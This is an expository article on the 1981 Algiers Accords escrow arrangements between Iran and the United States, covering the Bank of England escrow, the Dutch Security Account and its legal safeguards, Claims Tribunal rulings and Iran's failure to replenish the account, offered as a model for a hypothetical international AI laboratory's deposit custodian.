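# Third-party custody of security deposits: the 1981 Algiers Accords escrow and its successors

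## The 1981 settlement between Iran and the United States and its escrow accounts

The Algiers Accords are two declarations that the government of Algeria issued on 19 January 1981 to settle the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States. Iran was holding 52 Americans, and the United States was holding about $10 billion of Iranian cash, securities and gold. Under the Accords, Iran freed the hostages and the United States gave up the assets, although more than half of the money went to pay or secure American claims before Iran received any. Because the two governments had broken off relations and neither would act first, the money passed through accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank, at the Bank of England in January 1981 and at a Dutch bank from August.

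An arrangement of this kind is an escrow, in which a third party holds money and releases it only on agreed conditions. Whoever holds the money, under whatever legal title, is its custodian. The main questions about any custodian are who decides when the money moves and who else could seize or freeze it first. An international AI laboratory, a research body that several states own and run together, would also need a custodian if its members posted money that they lose on leaving, and no member would want a rival to hold it.

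### The freeze and the lawsuits

On 4 November 1979 several hundred demonstrators overran the US embassy compound in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. The Shah, who had fled Iran that January during the revolution, had recently arrived in New York for medical treatment. The new government under Ayatollah Khomeini did nothing to end the seizure, and the Justice Department, in its history of the crisis, treats that inaction as an implicit endorsement. The last 52 hostages came home after 444 days.

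The United States froze Iranian state assets ten days into the dispute. By one account that the Justice Department repeats, at 4:45 on the morning of 14 November a Treasury watch officer read a French wire report that Iran was about to withdraw its deposits from American banks. The Treasury secretary woke President Jimmy Carter an hour later, and Carter signed the freeze at 8:00. *Executive Order 12170* (Carter, 1979) blocked the property of the Iranian government, its central bank and the bodies it controlled, but not the property of private Iranians. The freeze covered dollar deposits at the overseas branches of American banks, which led to litigation in French, English and German courts.

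No one knew that morning how much money was involved. The Justice Department later gave a figure of nearly $6 billion, which seems low compared with the roughly $10 billion transferred in 1981, even allowing for interest.

According to the White House announcement, *Blocking Iranian Government Property* (American Presidency Project, 1979), the freeze was meant to provide in an orderly way for the claims of the United States and its citizens on Iran. The money therefore served as security for American creditors from the first day. It was also the best thing Carter had to trade for the hostages, and the U.S. Supreme Court later described it as a "bargaining chip". These two uses conflicted, because the President could not offer Tehran money that creditors had tied up in court.

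The Treasury guarded against this early by issuing a rule on 15 November that voided any court order against Iranian property unless the government had licensed it. The Treasury kept the power to revoke any licence. On 26 November Carter licensed lawsuits against Iran but not final judgments. On 19 December the Treasury confirmed that plaintiffs could also obtain attachments, which are court orders that tie up a defendant's property before trial so that the plaintiff can collect if it wins. Dames & Moore, an American firm whose subsidiary had contracted to do site studies for an Iranian nuclear power plant, sued that day for $3,436,694.30 and won attachments against property of Iranian banks.

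Many others did the same. In a memorandum of 20 January 1981, the law firm Surrey & Morse counted more than 300 suits (Reagan Library, 2024). By then, most, if not all, of Iran's deposits at American branches of American banks, which totaled more than $2 billion, were under attachment or injunction.

### Why neither government would go first

In a direct exchange, whichever government acted first would have risked leaving the other with both the hostages and the money. If Iran had released the hostages first, several hundred plaintiffs would have urged Washington to keep the money. Each government had good reason to distrust the other. An American president had frozen Iran's reserves within hours of a press report, and Iran's government had left American diplomats in the hands of their captors.

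President Carter broke diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 April 1980. The State Department's Office of the Historian (2020) records that his administration had to rely on official and unofficial intermediaries because it had no direct contact with Iran. Algeria mediated the final settlement. It worked from four points that Iran's parliament had adopted on 2 November 1980, covering American non-intervention in Iran, the frozen assets, American claims against Iran and the wealth of the Shah's family.

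The settlement is unusual in form because Algeria announces what Iran and the United States have each promised, based on formal adherences it had received from both. It does so in the general declaration, the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). A companion declaration covers the settlement of claims. Annexed undertakings and a separate escrow agreement set the sums and the mechanics.

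An intermediary that only carries messages, however, does not solve the problem of who goes first. Someone also had to hold the money after it left American control and before Iran received it.

### The escrow at the Bank of England

In the January escrow, Algeria's central bank, the Banque Centrale d'Algérie, was the escrow agent, the party that holds the account in its name and instructs the bank. The Bank of England was the depositary, the bank that keeps the money on its books and acts only on instructions. The Algerian government had to confirm the release condition, the event or decision that requires a custodian to pay out or return the money. The condition here was that 52 people on a list the United States had given Algeria in November 1980 had safely left Iran.

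London was chosen partly because the Bank of England had loudly protested against the freezing of Iranian funds. The American magazine Time reported that Iran seemed likely to trust the Bank for that reason. The Bank also had little discretion to abuse. According to its *Report and accounts 1981* (1981), the US government and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York approached it early in January, and its role was to provide banking facilities to the escrow agent. The terms were not public at first. Two days after the release, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told a member of Parliament that the technical details remained confidential, according to Hansard (1981), the British parliamentary record.

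Before the frozen Iranian assets could be transferred, Carter had to clear creditors' claims on them. Carter (1981), in *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, reported to Congress that he had nullified all rights acquired in the assets since the freeze, by attachment or otherwise. He also ordered banks to reverse any set-offs, where they had taken Iranian deposits to cover Iranian debts.

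The New York Fed then had to sell the US government securities it held for Iran and send the proceeds to London, along with Iran's other securities and its gold. The gold came to 1,632,917.779 ounces, which the parties agreed to value at $939.7 million, or about $575 an ounce. Overseas branches of American banks sent their Iranian deposits with interest. All of this went first into the Fed's account at the Bank of England, so it remained under American control. On the morning of 20 January, the Bank of England, the Fed and the Algerian central bank signed their agreement, and about $8 billion passed into the escrow accounts. Six British banks had taken the dollar deposits while the Bank of England held them, so that the money would earn interest.

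Once the Algerian central bank gave notice that assets worth $7.955 billion had arrived, Iran had to bring about the hostages' departure immediately. Iran could thus confirm, before releasing anyone, that the money had left the United States, though the United States had not yet lost it. When the hostages were out, the Algerian government would certify this in writing to its central bank, which would immediately tell the Bank of England to pay.

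The exit clause did much of the work. At any time before the certificate, either government could end its commitments on 72 hours' notice. What happened then depended on where the hostages were:

- If the United States gave notice and Algeria certified the departure within the 72 hours, the money moved as planned, as if there had been no notice.
- If the 72 hours ran out with no certificate, the money went back to the United States.
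- If Iran gave notice, the money went back to the United States as well.

Under the escrow terms, neither side could gain by backing out. The United States could not wait for the hostages' plane to take off and then cancel to keep the money, because Iran had three days to complete its side and collect. Iran had no way to get the money without releasing the hostages.

Read literally, the declaration required the money to be returned as soon as Iran gave notice, whereas the escrow agreement required 72 hours to pass after notice from either side. There was also no deadline, so if Algeria certified nothing and neither government gave notice, the money stayed in London by default. That was tolerable because the United States could end the wait with a single letter, but a depositor without such a right could wait for a very long time.

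The arrangement also relied heavily on Algeria to certify truthfully that the hostages had left Iran. A false certificate would have released the money immediately, and the remedy would have been a later claim before a tribunal that did not yet exist. Nobody seems to have worried much about this, with good reason, because the whole world could check whether 52 named people had left the country. As a further protection, nobody could amend or cancel the escrow agreement without the written consent of all four signatories: the US government, the New York Fed, the Algerian central bank and Bank Markazi, the central bank of Iran.

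The arrangement lasted less than a day. Later on 20 January, Algeria was satisfied that the hostages had left, and the Bank of England paid out on the Algerian central bank's instructions.

The speed mattered because Ronald Reagan replaced Carter as president that same day. By 29 January the Justice Department (1981) had advised in a memorandum that the United States, as the coerced party, might choose to repudiate the agreement, and had noted that this would raise questions about assets in escrow or still frozen at home. After a review, the State Department announced that the government would carry out the agreements strictly, but added that the new administration would never have negotiated them. By then the hostages were free and most of the $8 billion had left escrow. If the money had still been in London awaiting its release condition, the new government could have used the 72-hour clause,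 and Iran would have had to get the hostages out within three days or lose the deal.

The $8 billion was only partly a forfeitable deposit, meaning money that a member pays in advance and loses if it breaks or leaves an agreement. It worked like one for a few hours, since Iran would have lost its claim to the transfer by keeping the hostages. But Iran had not chosen to post the money; the United States had frozen it fourteen months earlier. If the money had gone back to the United States, it would presumably have been frozen again, with Iran still the owner. A true forfeitable deposit requires more of both the owner, who must hand over money it could have kept, and the custodian, who may have to pay it to someone else permanently.

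### Where the $8 billion went

The undertakings split the escrowed assets three ways.

| Purpose | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Syndicated bank loans to Iran | $3.667 billion | Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to pay the lenders |
| Disputed and remaining bank claims | $1.418 billion | Escrow account at the Bank of England |
| Remainder, for Iran | about $2.870 billion | Bank Markazi |
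| **Total** | **$7.955 billion** | |

The undertakings give the figures for the banks, and Carter gave Congress the same ones, rounding the larger to $3.67 billion. Iran was to receive the remainder, for which the undertakings give no figure. Subtracting the two bank amounts from the agreed total of $7.955 billion leaves $2.870 billion. That total is consistent with the "approximately" $8 billion in the Bank of England's report and in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000).

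Iran therefore got free use of a little over a third of its money that day. The rest went to lenders or stayed in reserve for them. Accounts that describe the deal as a payment of $8 billion to Iran can obscure this.

The $3.667 billion covered syndicated loans, which a group of banks makes together. It paid off principal and interest up to the end of 1980 on every such loan to Iran, or with an Iranian guarantee, in which at least one American bank had taken part. This included what Iran owed to the foreign banks in each group. The money went into Dollar Account No. 1 at the New York Fed, and the two governments later fought over the account's surplus.

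The negotiators set aside the $1.418 billion because the banks and Iran could not agree on how much they owed each other. Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* described differences over the size of the loans and the interest earned on the frozen deposits. Bank of America alone held $1.8 billion of Iranian cash. Twelve representatives of the banks and their advisers flew to Algiers in a US Air Force jet to help, but settling every account would have delayed the hostages' release. Reserving money for the disputed amounts allowed the rest of the agreement to proceed.

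This second escrow had a different release condition. Bank Markazi and each American bank were to meet and try to agree on what Iran owed. If they agreed, they certified the amount to the Algerian central bank, which instructed the Bank of England to pay. If they had not agreed within 30 days, either could take the dispute to an arbitration panel they chose together. If they could not settle on a panel within another 30 days, the dispute went to the new claims tribunal. The presiding arbitrator then certified the amount. Any money left at the end belonged to Bank Markazi.

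Algeria only passed on a number that the parties or an arbitrator had given it, and did not have to form a view about interest rates. The difficulty had moved from the custodian to whoever decided the number, whereas with the hostages there had been almost nothing to decide.

### The claims that remained

The January escrow dealt with governments and banks, so it did not help Dames & Moore or the other companies and individuals suing Iran. They still had only their attachments on about $2 billion in deposits at American branches. Under the Accords, the United States had promised to end the lawsuits, nullify the attachments and move the deposits out of the country by 19 July 1981.

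Dames & Moore went back to court to block enforcement of the settlement. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the government. It reasoned that the attachments had been revocable from the start, and that a president could not use frozen assets to bargain if creditors could tie them up permanently. The Court also gave weight to the claimants' ability to take their claims to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal.

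The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague decides claims by Americans against Iran, and by Iranians against the United States, that arise from debts, contracts, expropriations and other measures affecting property. It also hears the two governments' contract claims against each other and disputes about the meaning or performance of the Accords. It has no jurisdiction over claims about the hostage-taking itself or claims under contracts that reserve all disputes for Iranian courts. Each government appoints three of the Tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the remaining three. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses under the arbitration rules of the United Nations trade law commission. The Tribunal's awards are final and binding.

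A tribunal can find that Iran owes money without being able to make Iran pay. Surrey & Morse estimated that claimants other than banks had sued Iran for about $3 billion, and that people who had registered claims with the Treasury but had not sued would perhaps add several billion more. The firm acknowledged that initial claims tend to be high. The process would also be slow, since the parties had six months to settle among themselves and claimants then had until at least January 1982 to file.

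Surrey & Morse pointed out that the Iranian assets then in the United States would almost certainly be gone by the time of the first awards against Iran. A winning claimant could try to enforce its award in any country's courts, but only under that country's law, and many countries protect the property of foreign governments from seizure. An American contractor that won in The Hague might then spend years looking for an Iranian bank account that a court would let it seize.

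The claimants therefore needed money that would remain available after the hostages had gone home and the freeze had ended. The Accords created the Security Account for this purpose, with $1 billion from the deposits in American branches. The account ended up with a Dutch bank, and Iran promised to replenish it. The two governments never agreed on why the account existed. In later proceedings before the Tribunal, the United States said it had accepted the account in exchange for lifting its restraints on Iranian property, while Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, testified in support of Iran's position that the account had been a voluntary gesture. The London escrow had needed to last only hours, but the Security Account had to last until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it.

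## The case for a neutral central bank: how the Dutch Security Account was built

The Security Account had to keep Iranian money for years in a place where Iran could not withdraw it and Iran's other creditors could not seize it. A neutral central bank suits that job because it has no claim on the money and its government can promise by treaty to keep the courts away from the account. The best safeguard against the bank favoring one side, or being pressured to, was that the negotiators of 1981 left it almost nothing to decide when they divided up the work.

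### The four signatories

In the general declaration, Iran and the United States promised to choose a "mutually agreeable central bank" to hold the money on Algeria's instructions. They chose De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank of the Netherlands. DNB agreed to manage a separate company, the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, which became the depositary, so the money was not on DNB's own books.

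Four banks signed the detailed rules, known as the Technical Agreement, on 17 August 1981. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal later quoted several of its clauses, and they show a clear division of roles:

- Algeria's central bank is the escrow agent, as it was in London.
- The Settlement Bank is the depositary, and it also has to warn the others when the balance runs low.
- The New York Fed signed as fiscal agent of the United States. It delivered the money in 1981 and receives payments due to American claimants.
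- Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, has to refill the account.

Neither Iran nor the United States can order the Settlement Bank to pay. Algeria's central bank can, but it does not hold the money. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal also noted in *Case A/1* (1982) that the parties had barred the central bank from acting outside its written instructions. Misdirecting a payment would require two banks in two countries to break the same agreement.

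Iran's first proposal was simpler but less safe. In a message of 21 December 1980, which the Tribunal later quoted, Iran offered to deposit $1 billion with the Algerian government as a guarantee and never to let the balance drop below $500 million. The Accords kept both figures. But under Iran's plan the Algerian government would have held the money and presumably paid it out as well, so claimants would have had to trust one government with both jobs.

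The separate Dutch company, the oddest part of the design, still exists. According to DNB's *Annual Report 2025*, DNB owns all the shares in the Settlement Bank but leaves it out of its consolidated accounts because it has no influence over the company's policy. The report describes the company, which has only €9 million in equity, as "entirely controlled by external parties". The neutral central bank therefore contributes its name and management, but the other signatories set the rules.

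The general declaration allowed 30 days for the depositary arrangements, but the parties needed almost seven months. President Reagan's September 1981 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1981) dates the transfer of the money to 18 August, a month after the 19 July deadline. The delay did little harm because the hostages were already home. The parties could not have used this model for the January exchange, which was over within a day.

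### How the money reached the account

The US Treasury collected the deposits through a regulation, *31 C.F.R. Subpart B*, which "licensed, authorized, directed and compelled" bank offices in the United States to send their Iranian government deposits to the New York Fed by 11 a.m. on 10 July 1981, with interest at commercially reasonable rates from the day of the freeze. The Treasury used the same four verbs to make the Fed sign escrow agreements with the Settlement Bank. This seemingly excessive wording presumably gave each bank an answer to any creditor who complained that it had handed over attached money.

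The deadline fell eight days after the Supreme Court's decision in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. The money then stayed at the Fed for about a month because there was no account in Amsterdam to receive it. After that, $2.038 billion went to the Settlement Bank.

The Technical Agreement divided the Security Account into three accounts. Deposits were to enter Account A, from which half would go to Account B and half to Iran until Account B held $1 billion. After that, Iran was to receive everything. If the deposits had come in over several months, Iran would have received a share of each installment. In fact, half of the $2.038 billion deposited was $1.019 billion, just over the ceiling, so $1 billion went into Account B and Iran received the other $1.038 billion.

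Account B holds the money for paying awards. When its balance falls below $500 million, the Settlement Bank must notify the other three signatories, and Bank Markazi must then "promptly" deposit enough to restore that minimum. The opening balance alone would not have been enough. By Surrey & Morse's estimate, it could have covered perhaps a third of the face value of the lawsuits by claimants other than banks.

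The floor is a fixed sum that does not shrink as the Tribunal works through its cases. This looks wasteful, and Iran later objected to it on those grounds. In the case that the Tribunal decided in 2000, the United States replied that a fixed floor saves anyone from guessing in advance what the remaining claims are worth. This is a persuasive argument for the design, because a floor that followed the value of pending claims would need someone to estimate them. The custodian would be the worst choice, since either side could accuse it of prejudging the cases. A more serious weakness is that the Settlement Bank can only send a notice and cannot make Bank Markazi pay. From 1992, Iran let the balance stay below the floor.

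Account C receives the interest on Account B. The Accords call the Security Account "interest-bearing" but do not specify who should receive the interest, and the two governments soon argued about it before the Tribunal.

Iran gets the remaining balance once the Tribunal's President certifies to Algeria's central bank that Iran has satisfied every award. In 1982 the President was Gunnar Lagergren, a Swedish judge and one of the three members whom neither government had appointed. The Accords set no date for the certificate, so by default the money stays in Amsterdam. This favors the claimants because Iran cannot get the balance back by waiting, and it no longer has the right it had in January to end the arrangement on 72 hours' notice.

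The drawback for Iran is that the arrangement can last for decades. The Settlement Bank still existed at the end of 2025, which suggests that no President had yet issued the certificate. The Dutch government's entry for its 1981 agreement with Algeria about the account, *Exchange of Notes between the Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (Treaty Database, 1981), also shows no termination.

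### One award from decision to payment

The claim of Sun Company, an American oil company, shows how the account pays. Sun filed its claim against Iran and the National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC) on 9 November 1981, over a 1965 agreement that Sun and three other companies had made with NIOC. Iran and NIOC filed defenses and counterclaims. The parties settled for $130,450,000 on 14 August 1992.

The parties wanted the settlement paid from the account, so they needed an award. On 28 September they asked the Tribunal to record the settlement as an award on agreed terms, which would make their agreement a binding decision. Three weeks later, one of the three-member chambers of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did so in its *Award on Agreed Terms* (1992). The chamber had reason to act quickly because, unless the parties agreed otherwise, the settlement would lapse if the award was not final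 within 30 days of their request, and the case would resume where it had stopped.

From there the payment went through these steps:

1. The chamber ordered payment to Sun out of the Security Account and passed the award to the Tribunal's President.
2. The President notified Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent.
3. Algeria's central bank instructed the Settlement Bank to pay.
4. The Settlement Bank sent the money to the New York Fed for Sun.

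Under the settlement, Iran's side had paid once the Fed received the money, so it was not responsible for any later problem between the Fed and Sun. Once payment was made, each side released the other from all claims in the case, and they divided their interests in LAPCO, a company in which Sun held shares, without further paperwork. Much as in the January escrow, neither side had to give up anything before the money arrived.

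No one in Tehran had to approve the payment after the award. Iran had already signed the settlement, so Sun's experience is weak evidence of what the account could do against a reluctant debtor. But if Iran had fought the case and lost, the President would still have notified the same escrow agent, and the payment would have needed no consent from Iran beyond what it gave in January 1981. The model's main strength is that Iran handed over the money before the Tribunal heard any cases, so a winning claimant does not have to search for Iranian property.

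The account could also pay for many claims at once. In another award on agreed terms, published online by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), Iran agreed to pay the US government $105 million from the account to end a long list of claims of less than $250,000 each, along with four other cases. Neither Algeria's central bank nor the Settlement Bank had to know what any of the small claimants had lost.

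The third step is probably the weakest. If Algeria's central bank did nothing after the President's notice, the Settlement Bank would have no instruction to act on. The New York Fed could then sue Algeria's central bank under the Technical Agreement. Sun could not have sued under it, since it had not signed the agreement.

### The Dutch notes and what they protected

The contract among the four banks did not bind Dutch courts, so another creditor of Iran could still have asked a court in Amsterdam for the money. To prevent this, the Netherlands made a short treaty with each of the three other governments by exchanging diplomatic notes in July and August 1981. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, published all three under titles that begin the same way, starting with the American one, *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (Tractatenblad,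 1981).

The American and Iranian notes give the account the single purpose of securing and paying claims under the Tribunal's awards. They also limit the Settlement Bank to the tasks in the notes and the Technical Agreement. The bank cannot, for instance, lend the money to the Dutch government or use it to pay Iran's other debts.

Two kinds of immunity support that purpose. The first is immunity from attachment, which bars courts from seizing the money to pay the owner's or the custodian's creditors. It covers money in the account and any that the Settlement Bank has placed with other banks. The second is immunity from suit. Outsiders cannot sue DNB or the Settlement Bank over the money's presence in the Netherlands or how they manage it. The countries that signed also promised not to enforce foreign judgments against the two banks on those subjects. The banks may appear in court to claim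 their immunity without losing it.

Algeria's central bank also needed protection, because the account is in its name. The Algerian notes in the Tractatenblad give it immunity in Dutch courts for its work as escrow agent. If it brings a case there, it accepts the court's jurisdiction, including over related counterclaims.

The notes differ in ways that reflect what each government feared:

| | American notes | Iranian notes | Algerian notes |
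|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 July 1981 | 13 August 1981 | 10 and 13 July 1981 |
| Protection of the money | Attachment | Attachment, enforcement of judgments, writs of execution | No separate clause |
| Banks immune from suit | DNB and Settlement Bank, in both countries | DNB and Settlement Bank, in both countries | Algeria's central bank, in the Netherlands |
| Investment | None in the United States or Iran | As the Technical Agreement allows | No clause |
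| Private settlements | No clause | Payable if the two governments agree or the Tribunal so decides | No clause |

Iran obtained the broader protection for the money. The American text protects it only from attachment, so a creditor who had already won in court might have argued that the text did not cover execution, which, unlike attachment, takes property after a judgment. The Iranian notes in the Tractatenblad cover execution as well and make both governments responsible for putting the immunities into effect. Iran had good reason to insist, since the money was Iranian and Iran's creditors were the most likely to try to seize it.

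The investment clauses are harder to reconcile. The American notes forbid the Settlement Bank to invest the funds in the United States or Iran. The corresponding clause in the Iranian notes says only that nothing in it prevents investment in accordance with the Technical Agreement. The bank could comply with both by following the Technical Agreement and not investing in either country, but Iran's treaty with the Dutch does not include the ban.

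The ban is meant to keep the money out of places like New York and Tehran, where one of the parties could reach it. But a deposit at the Paris branch of a New York bank is arguably not an investment "in the United States", so the wording may allow it. Such a deposit could still be at risk, because the 1979 freeze also covered dollars at the overseas branches of American banks.

The immunity also doesn't apply everywhere the ban allows the money to be held. The American notes protect the money only in the Netherlands and the United States, and the Iranian notes only in the Netherlands and Iran. If the Settlement Bank obeyed the ban and placed dollars with a bank in Frankfurt or London, neither treaty would bind the courts there. The notes also don't cover a freeze by executive order, which is how the United States had originally blocked the money. On paper, the money was safest if it never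 left the Netherlands.

### Why a bank would take the job

The arrangement looked like poor business for the Settlement Bank. According to the Tribunal's ruling in *Case A/1*, the fee was $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, which was 0.18 percent of the opening balance. The bank could not keep any of the earnings on the money, and it would stand between two hostile governments and several hundred angry plaintiffs. The other signatories therefore had to remove most of the risk.

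Under Article 18(b) of the Technical Agreement, which the Tribunal quotes in full, the four signatories may take disputes to the courts in Amsterdam, to the courts of a country where the defendant has a permanent business establishment, or to the Tribunal, but they can sue the Settlement Bank only in Amsterdam. Neither the Settlement Bank nor Algeria's central bank is bound by a Tribunal decision that "adversely affects its rights or privileges" under the agreement.

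The exemption from the Tribunal's rulings protects the bank that holds the Tribunal's money. The two governments appoint most of the Tribunal's members, and the bank appoints none. Without the exemption, the governments could have argued a case between themselves and obtained a ruling that cut the bank's fee or gave it new duties. The bank must still pay awards on instruction, because doing so is its duty under the agreement and takes away none of its rights.

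The same article waives immunity only when one signatory sues another, and only in the courts named there or before the Tribunal. The Fed can therefore sue the Settlement Bank in Amsterdam if the bank fails to pay as instructed, whereas a disappointed claimant still faces the immunity in the notes. This division seems right, because the signatories would find it hard to trust a custodian with $1 billion if they couldn't sue it, but few banks would want the job if it exposed them to suits from everyone.

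According to Reagan's report in the Reagan Library, the United States agreed to provide the Dutch central bank (DNB) with up to $500 million in special liquidity support if lawsuits over the account weakened the bank's ability to defend the guilder, the Dutch currency. Central banks support a currency by selling their foreign reserves, and the Dutch may have feared that a plaintiff would persuade a foreign court to tie up DNB's own dollars. Putting the money in a separate company made that less likely, but the Dutch evidently still wanted the American commitment.

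That promise complicates the claim that the custodian was neutral, since the custodian relied on one of the two parties for emergency support. However, the Settlement Bank had few decisions in which it could have favored that party in return. Such reliance would matter more for a custodian that had to judge whether a deposit was lost.

### The questions the drafters left open

The four banks signed the Technical Agreement before the two governments had agreed on everything in it. Reagan told Congress of four open questions: who should get the interest, who should pay the fee, who should compensate the Dutch banks for any losses, and whether the account could pay private settlements. The governments sent all four to the Tribunal as Case A/1.

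In the meantime they agreed on temporary rules that let the Settlement Bank start work and collect its fee while the governments were still arguing about who owed it. Interest went into Account C. The New York Fed would pay half of the monthly fee, $75,000, and the Settlement Bank could take the other half out of the interest before crediting the rest. If the Tribunal later chose a different split, the side that had underpaid would make up the difference through a special adjustment account at Algeria's central bank.

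The Tribunal dealt with settlements first, on 14 May 1982, and considered what test to apply before turning one into an award. According to the case report *Iran-United States (Case A/1)* (1985), the Tribunal has a duty to consider whether it has jurisdiction. This check protects the other claimants, because without it Iran and a friendly company could have settled an unrelated debt and paid it from money the others were relying on.

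On 3 August the Tribunal decided the other three questions. Only the one about interest involved a lot of money. Short-term dollar rates had mostly been above 10 percent since the account opened, so $1 billion could earn more than $100 million a year.

Iran wanted the interest as it accrued. It argued that the funds were Iranian property, that it had agreed to leave no more than $1 billion in the account, and that a sovereign state could not owe more than it had explicitly accepted. It also pointed out that American negotiators had offered to credit the interest to Iran in August 1981. The United States later told the Tribunal that Iran had also said repeatedly that there was no need to add interest to the account, because Iran had promised to refill it.

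The United States wanted the interest to stay in the Security Account and help pay awards. It argued that the $1 billion figure limited only the first deposit. It said that banks normally credit interest to the account that earned it, and that Algeria's central bank had no authority to send any of the interest to Iran. It also called the phrase "Iranian property" misleading, because Iran had a right only to what remained after the last award.

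The Tribunal accepted neither position. It found that the text did not settle the matter, and it refused to consider the August offer because parties must be able to make confidential proposals that will not later be used against them. The governments had been very precise about other technical points, so their silence on interest meant they had never agreed on it. Banking custom offered little guidance, because parties to an ordinary escrow would have written the answer into their contract.

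The Tribunal then considered the purpose of the Accords, which it described as a careful balance between Iran's rights as owner and the security of the American claimants. It left the interest in the separate account, where it would earn further interest. Iran would receive this money together with any final balance of the Security Account, unless the two governments agreed otherwise. The Tribunal made one concession to Iran, allowing it to use the interest to refill the Security Account without American consent.

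The ruling seems closer in practice to the American position, though it was formally neutral, as the Tribunal said. Until the account closed, Iran could use the interest only to pay American claimants. But the ruling also made it much easier for Iran to keep its promise to refill the account, since it could do so with money it could not otherwise use. The arbitrators also divided over the interest, and the dissent and separate opinions marked beside their signatures all concern it.

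Iran argued that the United States should pay the whole fee. The New York Fed had agreed in January to cover the Bank of England's losses and expenses, and Iran saw the Dutch account as part of the same arrangement. Iran also said that the account existed only to pay Americans, gave Iran nothing, and deprived it of a considerable sum. This is hard to reconcile with Iran's later position that the account had been a voluntary gesture. The United States answered that Iran should pay at least half, because the account gave it an efficient way to clear its debts and because the two governments already shared the Tribunal's expenses.

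The Tribunal split the fee equally. It explained that the Fed had made its promise to the Bank of England in different circumstances, under an agreement that Iran had not signed, and that the Security Account had never been in London. The account and the Tribunal were parts of one system for settling claims, so it made sense to share their costs in the same way. The arbitrators declined to weigh who benefited more, since the account was only part of a larger bargain that both governments must have thought worth making.

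The last question was who would compensate the Dutch banks if the account caused them losses. Iran said the United States alone should do so. The United States wanted both governments to be jointly and severally liable, so that a bank could recover its whole loss from either one, and then to divide the loss between themselves according to fault. Iran objected that this would force the Tribunal to decide which government was more to blame.

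The Tribunal made both governments jointly and severally liable, expressly to protect the banks. This matters a great deal for the Settlement Bank, which has too little capital to cover a large loss by itself. It could recover the full amount from whichever government was more likely to pay, without having to prove which was at fault or collect half the money in Tehran. The two governments would then have to argue between themselves over how to divide the loss, a question the Tribunal put off until a case arose.

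## Whether the Security Account worked: payment of awards and Iran's refusal to refill it

American claimants eventually received about $2.5 billion from the Security Account. Iran considers this proof that the account worked, because everyone who won an award against Iran collected. The United States judges the account by Iran's promise to keep at least $500 million in it until the Tribunal's President certified that Iran had satisfied every award. From November 1992, Iran let the balance stay below that amount. In the American view, the account is no longer a guarantee if Iran may let it run down. The two governments agreed on most of the facts but argued before the Tribunal for eleven years about what followed from them.

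### What the account paid

In *Periodic Report on the 1979 Iran National Emergency*, US Treasury Secretary Mnuchin (2020) told Congress that successful American claimants had received $2,520,292,845.70 and that the Tribunal had resolved every private American claim. The Tribunal dealt with all of these claims, about 4,700, in its first 20 years, according to a State Department statement reported by The Jewish Press (2016).

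The payments began slowly. Reagan told Congress in November 1986 that they had reached about $681 million. By March 1994 they stood at $2.344 billion, or 93 percent of the final figure, according to Clinton (1994), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*. Clinton also broke down the Tribunal's 551 awards up to then:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| For American claimants, on agreed terms | 223 |
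| For American claimants, after a decision on the merits | 148 |
| For Iranian claimants | 56 |
| Claim dismissed for lack of jurisdiction | 84 |
| Claim dismissed on the merits | 37 |
| Withdrawal approved | 3 |
| **Total** | **551** |

Iran had agreed to the amount in three of every five awards that Americans won, as it did with Sun Company. The other 148 awards are better evidence that the design worked, because Iran lost those cases rather than settling them, and the winners still collected without having to pursue Iranian property through foreign courts.

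Most claimants hardly appear in this count, because the 1990 lump-sum settlement covered the claims of less than $250,000 each. The U.S. Foreign Claims Settlement Commission then decided who should share the money. It made 1,066 awards on 3,066 claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. The $57.8 million fund covered all of the principal but only 34.96 percent of the interest. Iran can fairly say that it paid what it had agreed to, but these claimants bore the shortfall.

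### How the refilling stopped

The initial $1 billion could not cover $2.5 billion in awards, so the account depended on new deposits. According to Reagan, it first fell below $500 million in January 1986. By March 1994 it had fallen below that level almost 50 times. Iran kept refilling it until October 1992.

For some years Iran refilled the Security Account without putting in new money. It used the interest, as the Tribunal had allowed in Case A/1, and transferred $874.5 million from the interest account, according to Clinton. Together with the opening balance, that came to almost $1.9 billion, about three quarters of what American claimants eventually received. Iran could not freely use any of this money, so its willingness to pay hardly mattered.

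After that, Iran refilled the account by selling oil to the United States under licences that the Treasury granted case by case. Clinton gives no total for these sales, but his other figures imply that they raised roughly $680 million. Iran was now depositing money that it could otherwise have spent. It made the last of these deposits on 8 October 1992.

On 5 November, after several large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million. The awards probably included the $130.45 million that a chamber had ordered for Sun the month before. The Settlement Bank telexed the other signatories the same day, as the Technical Agreement required. In January 1993 the American agent at the Tribunal wrote to urge his Iranian counterpart to take "immediate steps", but Iran did not restore the balance.

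Iran's main defense was that the account still held enough to pay any future award. That would have been hard to accept in 1992. Mosk, an American appointee to the Tribunal, wrote in *Concurring Opinion of Richard M. Mosk* (2000) that Americans then had more than $1.5 billion in claims outstanding. The account held about 17 cents for each dollar claimed. Mosk inferred that Iran's decision to stop refilling the account had nothing to do with the value of the pending claims.

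The later payments support Iran's position more than Mosk's figure does. The balances and totals that Clinton and Mnuchin reported imply that Americans received only about $218 million after 5 November 1992, which the $253.6 million would have covered with no further deposit. But nobody could have known that at the time, and a company negotiating a settlement in 1993 had to consider that the account might be empty before it won. Some claimants may have accepted less as a result, a loss that a record of paid awards would not show.

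### The 1996 deposit

The account received $15 million on 22 February 1996. In a report to Congress that year, Clinton called this Iran's first deposit since October 1992, although the money came from a payment the United States was making to Iran.

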